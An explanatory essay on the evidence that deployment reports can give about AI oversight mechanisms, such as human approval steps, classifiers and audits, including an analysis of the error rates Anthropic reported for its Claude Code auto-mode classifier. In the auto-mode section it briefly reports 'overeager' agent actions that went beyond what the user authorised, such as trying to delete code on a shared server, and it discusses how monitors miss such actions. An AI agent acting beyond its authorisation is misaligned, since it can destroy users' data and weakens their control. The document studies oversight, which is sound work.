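# What a single-deployment case study can show about an AI oversight mechanism

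## Deployment reports and the kinds of claim they make

An AI oversight mechanism is any arrangement meant to detect, stop or correct bad behaviour by an AI system. Examples include a person who must approve an action before the system carries it out, a program that watches for anomalies, an audit of past decisions, and a route by which people can appeal an automated judgment to a human. Usage varies a good deal. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for operational measures that work before or during deployment to prevent failures, and uses "oversight" for review after the fact and for governance, and "supervision" for the two together. The broader definition of an oversight mechanism given here covers both control and oversight in their sense.

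A deployment report is a published account of how an oversight mechanism performed in one real setting. These reports matter because regulators already rely on such mechanisms. The EU AI Act treats human oversight as an effective way to regulate AI, but Manheim and Homewood object that it gives no evidence for this. They also warn that a person assigned to approve decisions a computer has already made may provide only "a veneer of human oversight". Whether a particular approval step works as a safeguard is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from organizations that use such steps.

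Different people write these reports. Larkfield, an invented company, sells an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) for managing its clients' databases. Before the agent deletes or overwrites anything, a Larkfield employee sees the request and approves or refuses it.

- **A developer's own account.** Larkfield's engineers post the number of requests and the share that reviewers refused on the company's website.
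- **A self-published paper.** A consultant who installed the system for one client puts a paper online, with no editor or referee between the draft and its readers.
- **An incident investigation.** The agent wipes a client's billing records in spite of the approval step, and an investigator reconstructs the hour before the loss from logs and interviews.
- **An academic study of a public agency.** University researchers examine how officials treat a computer's recommendations. Researchers have done this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff see a computed risk score as they decide which calls to investigate.

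### Cases, counterfactuals and validity

The case in a deployment report is the deployment itself: one company, one agent and one approval step over some period. George and Bennett's *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* defines a case as an instance of a class of events. Levy's *Case Studies* (2008) therefore treats what a study is a case *of* as the central question about it. Larkfield could be a case of human approval, of database administration, or of employees working through a long queue. The answer determines which other settings the report might be informative about. Levy also stresses that a case is not the same as an observation, and a single deployment may contain thousands of observations.

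The boundary of the case is partly a choice. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human quality check at the end, which a manager can describe as an automated line with a separate overseer or as one system that includes a person. At Larkfield, the choice affects how one interprets an approved deletion that turns out badly. It is an agent error that oversight failed to catch if the reviewer is outside the system, but a failure of the whole product if the reviewer is part of it.

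A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case without the mechanism, which nobody ever observes. When a reviewer refuses a request to delete a table of invoices, the refusal prevents a loss only if the deletion would otherwise have gone through and done damage. The database might have rejected the command anyway, or a backup might have restored the table overnight.

Counterfactual claims can be about the *effect of a cause*, which is how much a mechanism changes outcomes on average, or the *cause of an effect*, which is whether the mechanism produced a particular outcome that has already happened. Knowing the average does not settle the individual case. Suppose Larkfield sends a random half of its requests to a reviewer and lets the other half run without review. It counts 20 damaging deletions per 10,000 requests without review and 8 with it, so the effect of the cause is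 12 fewer per 10,000. If review never causes damage, it prevented exactly 12 damaging deletions per 10,000 requests. But the delay from review can also cause damage, because a command that was safe at noon may destroy new data if it runs at five. If delay caused all 8 of the remaining deletions, then review prevented 20 and caused 8. Both possibilities fit the same average, and neither identifies which requests review saved.

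Cartwright (2017) distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what caused an individual outcome. Randomised trials supply "anonymous" evidence, while case studies supply "individualised" evidence, meaning facts about that particular occasion.

The other standard pair of terms comes from Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the instance studied, and external validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. They call internal validity the basic minimum, without which nobody can interpret an experiment, and add that strengthening one kind may weaken the other. Larkfield could put an observer beside each reviewer and get excellent data on what reviewers do, but the observed reviewers may not behave like reviewers elsewhere.

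### Six claims about one approval system

Deployment reports contain claims of very different strength, often in neighbouring sentences. The table lists six kinds of claim, from least to most demanding, each with an invented sentence about Larkfield.

| Kind of claim | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| This can happen | "A reviewer approved a request that wiped a client's billing records." |
| This is how often it happened here | "From January to June, reviewers refused 600 of 40,000 requests." |
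| The mechanism caused this outcome | "The refusal on 3 March saved a client's invoices." |
| It works on average here | "Review cut damaging deletions at Larkfield from 20 to 8 per 10,000 requests." |
| It works by this route | "Losses fell because reviewers checked each request against the client's written instructions." |
| It will work elsewhere | "Review will cut damaging deletions at a hospital that uses the same agent." |

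A claim that **this can happen** needs only one well-documented instance. The author needs a record of the request, the approval and the damage, but doesn't need to count or compare anything. Such a claim can refute a much broader one. For example, one approved deletion that destroyed records disproves the claim that no damaging deletion ever gets past a human reviewer. A thousand successful refusals would not prove that claim, because the first failure may not have happened yet. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, makes the point with the philosopher Karl Popper's example that a single black swan refutes the proposition that all swans are white.

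The same logic applies to causes. In *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?*, Gerring (2004) argues that a single case study can disprove the claim that some factor is necessary or sufficient for an outcome, whereas proving such a claim generally takes more cases. The disproof holds only if the observation is correct and the claim is universal. If the reviewer clicked "approve" after the deletion had already run, the incident doesn't refute the claim. Nor can a single failure refute "Reviewers stop most damaging deletions". The salesman can also respond to a counterexample by narrowing his claim to "no *trained* reviewer", which covers fewer cases.

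A report that claims how often an event happened in a deployment needs a definition of the event, a total to divide by, a period, and a way to find events that went unnoticed. Larkfield's figure of 1.5 percent is the share of requests that were refused, not the share that were dangerous. Some refusals will have blocked harmless requests, and some approved requests will have done harm that nobody traced back to them. A claim about frequency does not yet involve causal reasoning, which is why Gerring finds case studies better suited to "what" and "how" questions than to "why" questions.

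To claim that **the mechanism caused this outcome**, the author needs facts about the occasion. For 3 March these would include whether the command was valid, whether the agent had permission to run it, whether another safeguard came after the reviewer, and whether a backup existed. Cartwright puts the general question as whether the programme, as implemented in that situation, produced the outcome there. Investigators weigh such facts by process tracing, which tests a causal explanation of one case against evidence about the steps between cause and outcome.

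**It works on average here.** This claim requires comparing requests with review to similar requests without it, and random assignment is the surest way to make the two groups similar. One site may be enough. Gerring ranks laboratory and field experiments first among research designs and statistical controls last, with natural experiments and thought experiments in between. By that ranking, a randomised trial inside Larkfield could be more convincing than a survey of fifty companies that has to adjust statistically for differences between companies with reviewers and companies without them.

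Either the third claim or this one can be established without the other. An investigator may show beyond reasonable doubt that a refusal saved the invoices on 3 March, even though review as a whole causes as much damage through delay as it prevents. A trial may establish review's average effect but leave in doubt whether any particular refusal prevented damage.

A deployment report may claim that the mechanism **works by a particular route**. Losses at Larkfield could fall because reviewers catch bad requests, because the agent proposes fewer deletions when it has information that a human will review them, or because the wait gives clients time to cancel. If the agent had become more cautious, the number of requests would drop, whereas if clients were cancelling, the log would show many withdrawn requests. The author therefore needs evidence on the intermediate steps as well as on the totals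 at the start and end of the process. In Gerring's view, intensive study of a single unit has a comparative advantage in providing such evidence.

**It will work elsewhere.** No amount of data from Larkfield can establish this on its own. The author also needs facts about the hospital, especially its support factors, the conditions that must be present for the mechanism to have its effect. If the reviewers succeeded by checking requests against written instructions, but the hospital's staff give instructions by telephone, the forecast is doubtful however good the trial was. Campbell and Stanley hold that researchers can never completely answer the question of external validity.

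### Can one case support an inference?

Social scientists have argued for decades over how many of these claims a single case can support. Campbell and Stanley took the strictest position in their 1963 text, which dealt mainly with research on teaching. They criticized the "one-shot case study", in which a researcher observes a single group once, after some treatment, and attributes whatever they observe to the treatment. They judged that such studies had "almost no scientific value" and thought it close to unethical to let students submit them as theses in education.

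Their reason was that scientific evidence involves at least one comparison. A researcher doing a one-shot study compares the result only with a general expectation of what would have happened otherwise. Collecting more detail about the observed case does not help, and they called the habit "misplaced precision". They advised making half as many observations and using the time saved to study a comparison case equally carefully. If Larkfield's engineers measured losses to two decimal places after introducing review, but had no measurements from before it or from requests that skipped it, their post would fit the one-shot design exactly.

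According to *Case Studies and Theory Development*, the share of *American Political Science Review* articles that used case studies fell from 70 percent in 1965 to under 10 percent in 1975. Campbell changed his mind about case studies in 1975. Flyvbjerg quotes him describing "an extreme oscillation away from my earlier dogmatic disparagement of case studies".

He was persuaded by the number of predictions that a theory makes inside one case. A theory that explains the main puzzle about a culture, he argued, also implies dozens of other things about it, and an alert researcher drops the theory unless most of them turn out to be true. A single case therefore gives the theory many chances to fail. As evidence, he pointed out that conscientious researchers often finish a case study with no explanation that satisfies them, which would not happen if one case could be made to fit any story. This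 is a fair point about conscientious researchers, but it offers no protection against a researcher who never looks for the other implications, or who keeps the theory after they prove false.

Flyvbjerg calls this a 180-degree turn, but the passages he quotes show a smaller change. In 1963 Campbell required a study to include a comparison. By 1975 he had found that a single case could provide one, but he still did not defend one-time observations with no comparison.

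Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba took a related position in *Designing Social Inquiry*, a 1994 book that applied the logic of statistical inference to qualitative research. They argued that a single observation cannot test a causal theory, because it cannot separate rival explanations, the measurement may be wrong, and chance may have produced the result. They therefore called for more observations, which can come from the cases already being studied. One of their examples is Helen Milner's study of why US trade policy was more protectionist in the 1920s than in the 1970s. Two periods gave her only two observations, too few to choose among explanations. So she examined industries and firms, and found that those with large multinational investments and greater dependence on exports were the least protectionist.

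Critics answered that this mistakes what a case study is for. *Case Studies and the Statistical Worldview* (2003), a review of the book, objects that a statistical outlook cannot explain why researchers sometimes attach importance to a single case. George and Bennett hold that researchers can learn what caused a particular event by examining it in detail. *George and Bennett on case study methodology* (2014) sets this position against the contingency of social life, where most outcomes come from unforeseen combinations of independent influences. For George and Bennett, tracing a process tests whether each step fits the sequence that the explanation requires. It does not enlarge the sample, but one step that does not fit can expose a flaw in the explanation. Suppose Larkfield's log shows that the database rejected the command of 3 March a second before the reviewer clicked "refuse". That one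 observation would refute the claim that the refusal saved the invoices. George and Bennett treat case studies, statistical methods and formal models as complementary.

Gerring takes a middle position. He agrees with the statisticians that all empirical evidence of causation is covariational, meaning that cause and effect must be seen, or at least imagined, to vary together. But he points out that almost any real case study contains such variation. A study of the French Revolution, for example, looks at France before and after, which makes two observations. In his table of research designs, the cell for a study with no variation is empty because such a study is logically impossible. Studying a single unit is still better for revealing mechanisms than for estimating average effects, and better for suggesting theories than for confirming them.

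Flyvbjerg offers the boldest defence, arguing that one can often generalise from a single case, depending on which case it is and how the researcher chose it. One of his examples is a study of affluent workers in Luton, an English industrial town. John Goldthorpe and his colleagues tested the thesis that prosperity was merging the working class into the middle class. They chose Luton because its high wages and social stability made it as favourable to the thesis as any place they could find. They found an autonomous working-class culture even there, and concluded that the thesis would probably fail in less favourable places too.

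The inference depends on the judgment that Luton was favourable, and Flyvbjerg describes getting a similar judgment wrong in his own research. He chose the Danish city of Aalborg because he assumed that rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else. If planning gave way to power in Aalborg, he reasoned, it would give way anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he discovered that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also far stronger than its counterparts elsewhere, so the argument no longer held.

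So these authors disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. None of them defends a causal claim that rests on a snapshot with no comparison. King, Keohane and Verba treat the evidence inside a case as more data of the ordinary kind, while George and Bennett think it has its own logic. They also differ over testing general theories. Flyvbjerg thinks the case study is ideal for falsifying them. Gerring grants this for invariant claims but doubts that researchers will, or should, give up a well-supported hypothesis because of one unit. Only Flyvbjerg denies that the study of human affairs can produce predictive theories at all, which makes a case study's inability to supply them a much smaller fault.

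Gerring's most useful point for deployment reports is that words such as "case" and "population" have a definite meaning only in relation to a particular proposition. If the proposition is that review reduces losses at Larkfield, each of the 40,000 requests bears on it. If it is that human review reduces losses at companies that run such agents, Larkfield is a single case, and would still be one if the same reviewers handled another 40,000 requests.

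## Find out why this deployment was studied and published

If a claim is about companies that run AI agents in general, Larkfield is one case among many, and a reader needs to find out why the report is about Larkfield. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, observe that scholars choose cases mainly on practical grounds of time, money, expertise and access. These are legitimate considerations, but they don't make a case better evidence, and they can produce misleading results. Seawright and Gerring therefore ask anyone who picked a case for convenience to work out afterwards how it compares with the rest of the population.

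Choosing cases at random would remove any suspicion of favouritism, but a random draw of a few cases is often unrepresentative. Seawright and Gerring had a computer draw samples of a variable that ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5. Across 500 samples of 1,000 cases, the sample means had a standard deviation of only 0.009. With five cases per sample it was 0.128, so a mean of 0.37 or 0.63 was not unusual. They conclude that researchers with few cases should choose deliberately. But *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* compared nine methods by simulation, and simple random sampling was among the three that generally did best at estimating causal effects. This dispute rarely matters for deployment reports, since hardly any of them choose their cases at random.

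### Typical, extreme and deviant cases

A case is *typical* if a general relationship predicts it well. Seawright and Gerring, for example, fit a curve relating national wealth to democracy in data from 1995, and 26 countries lay within one point of it on a 21-point democracy scale. Suppose that data from fifty companies showed reviewers' miss rate (the share of truly bad actions that get through) rising as their queues grew longer. Larkfield would be typical if its miss rate were about what its queue length predicts. Researchers use typical cases to study how a relationship comes about. If the proposed explanation is that busy reviewers stop reading the client's instructions, researchers could watch whether this happens at Larkfield. Finding that its busy reviewers kept reading them would count against the explanation.

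An *extreme* case lies far from the average on a single variable, and Seawright and Gerring treat it as a purely exploratory tool. Michigan's MiDAS system, which the state introduced in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, is extreme in the number of people it harmed. It automatically attributed fraud to roughly forty thousand recipients, according to *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), a study of six American systems. Recipients had a formal right of appeal but could hardly use it in practice. MiDAS is therefore useful for finding ways an appeal route can fail, but it is a poor guide to how often such failures occur.

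A *deviant* case lies far from what the general relationship predicts. In the fifty-company example, a company with the longest queue and almost no misses would be deviant. Investigators might discover that its software moves dangerous requests to the top of the queue, a factor nobody had thought to measure at the other companies. Once they add that factor to the model, the company may fit it. Levy warns that researchers can misuse this kind of study to explain away evidence against a theory they like.

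All three labels require data about other deployments. Seawright and Gerring say that their methods cannot work if the researcher has little or no information about the population. A developer that calls its deployment typical without giving figures for any others has offered no reason to believe the claim.

### Easy tests and hard tests

Two further types come from the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who argued in 1975 that some cases are "crucial" for testing a theory. Conditions in a *most-likely* case are so favourable that the theory should succeed, while those in a *least-likely* case are so unfavourable that it should fail. If a theory succeeds even in a least-likely case, it should succeed elsewhere too. Levy calls this reasoning the "Sinatra inference", after the song about making it in New York.

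A most-likely case for human review would be a Larkfield team of experienced reviewers who each see ten requests a day, with plenty of time and the client's written instructions. If they still approve a command that wipes a client's records, confidence in human review should fall sharply. A least-likely case would be one reviewer on a night shift with 400 requests, each with a plausible justification from the agent. If that reviewer catches every damaging request, confidence should rise sharply. Success in the easy setting and failure in the hard one are much less informative, because people already expected those results.

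Some invented probabilities show how large the difference can be. Suppose a reader thinks human review is equally likely, at 50 percent each, to be a robust safeguard or a weak one. "Success" means that reviewers catch every damaging request in a month.

| Setting | Chance of success if review is robust | Chance of success if review is weak | Belief that review is robust, after a success | Belief that review is robust, after a failure |
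|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Hard | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

In the hard setting, success is six times as likely when review is robust as when it is weak, so a success there raises the probability that review is robust from 50 percent to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86 percent. A success in the easy setting raises it only to 58 percent.

A case is stronger still if it is easy for one theory and hard for its rival. Levy's example is Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison presented the crisis as a most-likely case for the theory that a government acts as a single rational decision-maker, and as a least-likely case for theories about bureaucratic routine and internal bargaining. The evidence seemed to contradict many predictions of the first theory and to fit the other two. Evidence of bureaucratic routine was more surprising in the crisis than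 it would have been in an ordinary budget process.

The argument depends on judging the difficulty correctly. If the night-shift reviewer succeeded because the console highlighted every destructive command in red, the setting was easy, and the reader's belief should be nearer 58 percent than 86. Flyvbjerg's misjudgment of Aalborg was an error of this kind, and Rapport (2015), in *Hard Thinking about Hard and Easy Cases in Security Studies*, suggests that such errors are common. He counted at least 36 articles in one journal since 1997 that justified their choice of case by calling it hard or easy. The labels usually looked plausible, but closer investigation often raised doubts about whether the case was as hard or easy as its author had said. In the 1990s, scholars who explain international politics through norms and identity presented military security as an especially hard subject for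 their theories. Critics soon replied that the cases they had chosen were easy.

An audit in New York shows how people can label a case easy or hard to suit the result once they have seen it. The state's labor department said that its fraud-detection system had prevented more than $36 billion in fraud. The State Comptroller audited the system, and Dedyaev reports that the department could not document the figure and refused to give the auditors the data they needed for an independent assessment. The audit's findings were strong, but nobody forced the department to change anything. One could say that the audit failed under easy conditions, since an official auditor had found serious problems. A defender of audits could answer that the conditions were hard, because the Comptroller had no power to enforce the findings. Either description is easy to defend afterwards. Levy recommends that researchers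 specify in advance what evidence would lead them to accept or reject the theory, and they should also specify in advance how difficult the case is.

Rohlfing discusses an argument by Beach and Pedersen that most-likely and least-likely cases make no sense when the aim is to trace a mechanism. They have a point, at least when the question is how one refusal stopped one deletion. Answering that question requires a good record of the event, and it matters little whether anyone expected the refusal.

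### Choosing a case because of how it turned out

People write incident reports because something went wrong. Researchers call this *selecting on the outcome*, and it can make an unrelated factor look like a cause. Suppose a researcher collects ten disasters in which an AI agent destroyed a client's data despite human review, and in nine of them the reviewer had more than 200 requests waiting. To tell whether long queues matter, the researcher also needs to know how common they are at companies that had no disaster. If 100 companies use human review and 90 of them have queues that long, then 9 of the 90 had a disaster, as did 1 of the 10 with shorter queues. The rate is 10 percent in both groups, which the researcher could not have learned from the ten disasters alone, however detailed the reports were.

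Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed that the problem had affected respected research. She tested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed every time.

Selecting on the outcome can also hide a real cause. Levy notes that a sample of extreme outcomes leads researchers to underestimate causal effects. For example, a company with careful reviewers gets into a collection of disasters only if something else went badly wrong, such as a failed backup, so the careful companies in the collection look almost as bad as the careless ones.

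One important exception to the rule against this kind of selection concerns necessary conditions. Suppose the claim is that agents destroy data *only* where reviewers have long queues. Only a disaster at a company with a short queue can refute this, so a researcher should look for one among disasters, and the tenth disaster in the example does refute it. If all ten disasters had involved long queues, that would have done little to confirm the claim, because nine companies in ten have long queues anyway. To test whether a safeguard is *sufficient* to prevent disasters, the researcher should instead select companies that have the safeguard and look for a disaster among them.

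The other exception is process tracing. Levy reports that qualitative researchers do not consider selection on the outcome a problem here, because the method does not compare cases. An investigator can establish how one deletion got past a reviewer without studying the days when nothing happened. Seawright and Gerring defend extreme cases on different grounds, arguing that they do no harm as long as the researcher keeps ordinary cases in mind for comparison.

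### Who volunteers to be studied

Selection can distort the evidence even when nobody knows the outcome in advance, because organizations decide for themselves whether to take part. The clearest measurement of this comes from trials of a service sold by Opower, a company that mails households a two-page letter comparing their electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and offering tips for saving energy. Nearly all the utilities that bought the service ran it as a randomised trial, because it is easy to leave some households off a mailing list at random. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households at 58 American utilities, to check what a reader of the early results would have got wrong.

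The letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.71 percent at the first ten sites, about a third more than the 1.26 percent average at the next 101. The later figure is adjusted for how often the letters went out, but the same adjustment changes the earlier figure by only 0.04 percentage points.

Allcott also had detailed data on 508,000 households at the early sites, and he used two standard statistical methods to adjust for differences between early and later customers. The predictions were still too high, by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. One adjustment made the forecast worse, raising it when it should have lowered it, because more of the later homes had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

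The individual trials were sound, but their combined results were biased because the first utilities to sign up weren't typical. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to get their first ten. Utilities with richer and more environmentally minded customers were more likely to join, and those customers responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned utilities, where the letters had less effect, tended to wait until others had reported good results. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, so the effect shrank as they extended the programme. Allcott found little sign that anyone had picked the early utilities for their expected results, since neither the company nor the utilities knew much about how the effects would vary.

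Medicine is a closer parallel to human review because results in both depend on the skill of the people involved. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low mortality. After the results showed that the operation was relatively effective, its use nearly doubled, but later data showed significantly higher mortality at hospitals outside the trials. A trial of human review at a company with exceptional reviewers could likewise overstate how well review would work elsewhere.

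A programme can look less effective at an organization that volunteers for a study than it would elsewhere. Allcott points out that an innovative organization may already have many effective programmes, which leaves less for a new one to add. An AI company with strict permissions and hourly backups might volunteer its approval step for study, and researchers might find that the step prevents almost no losses because the other safeguards already prevent most of them. The same step could prevent many losses at a company without those safeguards.

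Nobody has run 111 randomised trials of an AI oversight mechanism, and the Opower figures do not apply to one. But selection could matter more for approval steps than for Opower's letter, which was nearly identical everywhere. Approval steps differ between companies in who reviews, how much the reviewers see and how long they have.

### What reaches the public record about AI

Publication adds another filter, because Larkfield's engineers see their own figures before they decide whether to post them, and perhaps before they let an outside researcher do so. Suppose twenty companies install the same approval step, and its true effect at each is to cut damaging deletions by 30 percent. Their trials are short, so by chance the measured cuts range from 10 to 50 percent. If only the companies that measured 40 percent or more publish, a reader will find several independent reports that all overstate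 the effect, and won't know how many others went unreleased. Opower's early sites really did save more electricity, whereas in this example the step works equally well everywhere and the published sites measured larger cuts by chance.

Incident databases have a different bias because they collect failures that became public. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms. They started with 1,365 records, removed categories such as malicious misuse, scams and copyright disputes, and kept 480 incidents from between 2020 and 2026. Companies' internal monitoring had detected only 24 of these (5 percent). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought the other 456 to light.

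Internal monitoring may catch far more than one failure in twenty. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably under-represents incidents that companies found and fixed before anyone else noticed. Suppose monitors caught 2,000 comparable failures, of which 24 became public, while outsiders found only the 456 in the database. Monitoring would then have caught 81 percent of the total.

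The study's most striking comparison is also partly circular. Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5 percent of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement, against 5.3 percent of the rest. They caution that the first group is small and that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in general. But their coding scheme also used how an incident came to light as part of the evidence for compliance, so detection by internal monitoring made a compliant rating more likely and accounts for some of the gap.

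Written records are also biased. Dedyaev acknowledges that they are densest where a change in a system led to conflict, so quieter changes may be missing. MiDAS led to years of litigation, a Michigan Supreme Court ruling and a $20 million settlement, and anyone can reconstruct what happened from the files. An agency that noticed a similar fault and corrected it within a week might leave only an internal memo.

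This matters for Dedyaev's main conclusion that welfare algorithms routinely drift from supporting people towards controlling them, and return only under outside pressure such as a court case or a scandal. A quiet return would leave few documents. The study includes one case chosen to test the limits of the argument, a homelessness-prevention programme in Los Angeles County where the conditions for drift were present but no drift occurred. That case shows that drift is not inevitable, but the study's six cases cannot show how common drift is, because they were chosen for the parts they play in a proposed mechanism.

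Authors can at least disclose how they chose their cases. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and included only those with enough primary documents to assess, which is itself a form of selection. But Rost names four candidates the study left out and explains why. Chinese regulation, for example, was excluded because the author lacked the reading ability to assess it. Rost also anticipates the complaint that one of the six, the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies, is so weak that including it skews the result, and therefore examines the main pattern both with and without it.

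### Questions to ask about selection

- **Who chose this deployment, and from how many?** A report should say how many organizations the researchers approached and how many refused.
- **Did the authors have the outcome in front of them when they chose the case?** If so, the case may still refute a universal claim or reveal a mechanism, but it cannot supply a rate.
- **What supports the label?** "Typical", "extreme" and "deviant" all require figures from other deployments.
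- **When did the authors decide that the conditions were easy or hard?** A dated plan is the best evidence. Failing that, ask whether a sceptic would have agreed with the description before seeing the result.
- **Why was this organization willing to take part?** Skilled reviewers may make the mechanism look unusually good, while strong backups may make it look unnecessary.
- **Who could have stopped publication, and had they seen the results?** The answer matters most for a developer's account of its own system.
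- **How would a quiet success or a quiet failure have come to the authors' attention?** If the only sources are lawsuits and news stories, neither would have.
- **In a study of several deployments, does the conclusion survive without the most convenient one?**

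## Check what was counted and what could have been missed

Even a well-chosen deployment can produce a misleading number, so a reader should check the counting before asking whether an oversight mechanism changed anything.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in March 2026, gives enough detail to practise these checks on. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 93 percent of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier (here, an AI model) decides in the user's place whether an action is acceptable.

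### What the auto mode figures measure

Anthropic tested the classifier on three collections of *tool calls*, the individual actions an agent takes to run a command, read a file or contact a website.

| Collection | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Real "overeager" actions | 52 | Let 17% through |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Let 5.7% through |

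In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete copies of the code on a shared server.

The 0.4 percent is a false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that a mechanism blocks, and it comes to about 40 of the 10,000 calls. Anthropic does not explain how it determined that those 40 were harmless. If ten of them were dangerous, the classifier correctly blocked those ten and the true rate was nearer 0.3 percent. Anthropic also does not specify whether the 10,000 calls include actions, such as reading files, that Claude Code allows without running the classifier. If 6,000 of the calls skipped the classifier, it evaluated only 4,000 and blocked 1 percent of them.

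The 17 percent is a miss rate. Anthropic did not publish the number of misses, but it was probably about nine, since nine out of 52 is 17.3 percent. This count is approximate because Anthropic also reports a 6.6 percent miss rate for the classifier's first stage, which no whole number out of 52 produces (three would be 5.8 percent and four would be 7.7). Perhaps the company averaged several runs.

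With so few actions, chance matters a good deal. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated samples. One common method, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, uses the observed share *p*, the sample size *n* and a constant *z* of 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For nine misses in 52, this gives (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074, so the classifier might miss anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent of overeager actions.

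The interval accounts only for chance, as if the 52 were a random sample of all overeager actions. But Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the collection excludes any overeager action that an employee approved and nobody noticed later. Suppose there were 30 such actions, and the classifier would have missed half of them because the same innocent appearance that misled the employee also misled it. The miss rate would then be 24 in 82, or 29 percent. The bias could also run the other way, since a classifier may catch things that tired people overlook. Finding out would require a search for the unnoticed actions.

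Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage of the classifier, and a system usually does better on examples that guided its design than on new ones. The 5.7 percent miss rate on synthetic leaks has a much narrower interval, about 4 to 7 percent, but it comes from attempts generated for the test. A reader who wants to know how the classifier handles real overeager actions has to rely on the 52. To its credit, Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number" and advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

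These rates alone don't show how many dangerous actions get through in a day, because that also depends on how often the agent attempts them. If 10 calls in every 10,000 are dangerous, a classifier with these error rates will stop about 8, let 2 through and block 40 harmless calls, which means five in six blocks will be false alarms. If 100 in 10,000 are dangerous, it will let 17 through, and most of its blocks will be correct.

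### Why high agreement is ambiguous

Anthropic attributes the 93 percent approval rate partly to "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate was 97 percent by August. The company took this as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. That may be right, but attentive users would also approve nearly everything if the agent nearly always proposed sensible commands.

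Larkfield's reviewers refused 600 of 40,000 requests, an approval rate of 98.5 percent. Both of the situations below would produce that figure.

| | Good agent, careful reviewers | Poor agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 600 | 3,000 |
| Dangerous requests refused | 540 | 300 |
| Harmless requests refused | 60 | 300 |
| Total refused | 600 | 600 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 90% |

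The same question arises with VioGén, a program Spain's police use to score the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be abused again. Officers can overrule the score, but The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, reports that they accept it about 95 percent of the time. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, said such agreement might reflect justified trust but questioned how much independent judgment remained.

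The less comfortable explanation deserves to be taken seriously. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that people may fear the consequences of overruling a recommendation that later proves correct, or feel unqualified to challenge it. It also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. So experts can follow bad advice, though we can't infer from the experiment how often Spanish officers do.

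The Times also found that some women whom VioGén had placed at low or no risk suffered further abuse, and that dozens were murdered. These deaths do not show whether the police were inattentive, because even an accurate low score leaves some risk, and about 85 percent of more than 100,000 active cases had scores indicating little risk. To judge the officers, an investigator would have to examine what they knew when they accepted each score, and whether that knowledge gave them reason to overrule it.

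A higher override rate is also not necessarily better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites work by Stevenson and Doleac on judges who received an algorithm's advice about sentencing. Defendants' age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when the judges departed from that advice. A court could report those departures as evidence of independent human judgment.

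Comparing how the same people respond to different requests can reveal more. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of action requests. Users are evidently willing to disagree with the agent. But people expect to revise plans, and may reject one merely because they prefer another approach, so the gap does not show that they should have refused more action requests.

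Data on users' experience are just as hard to interpret. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes both changes to users switching from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

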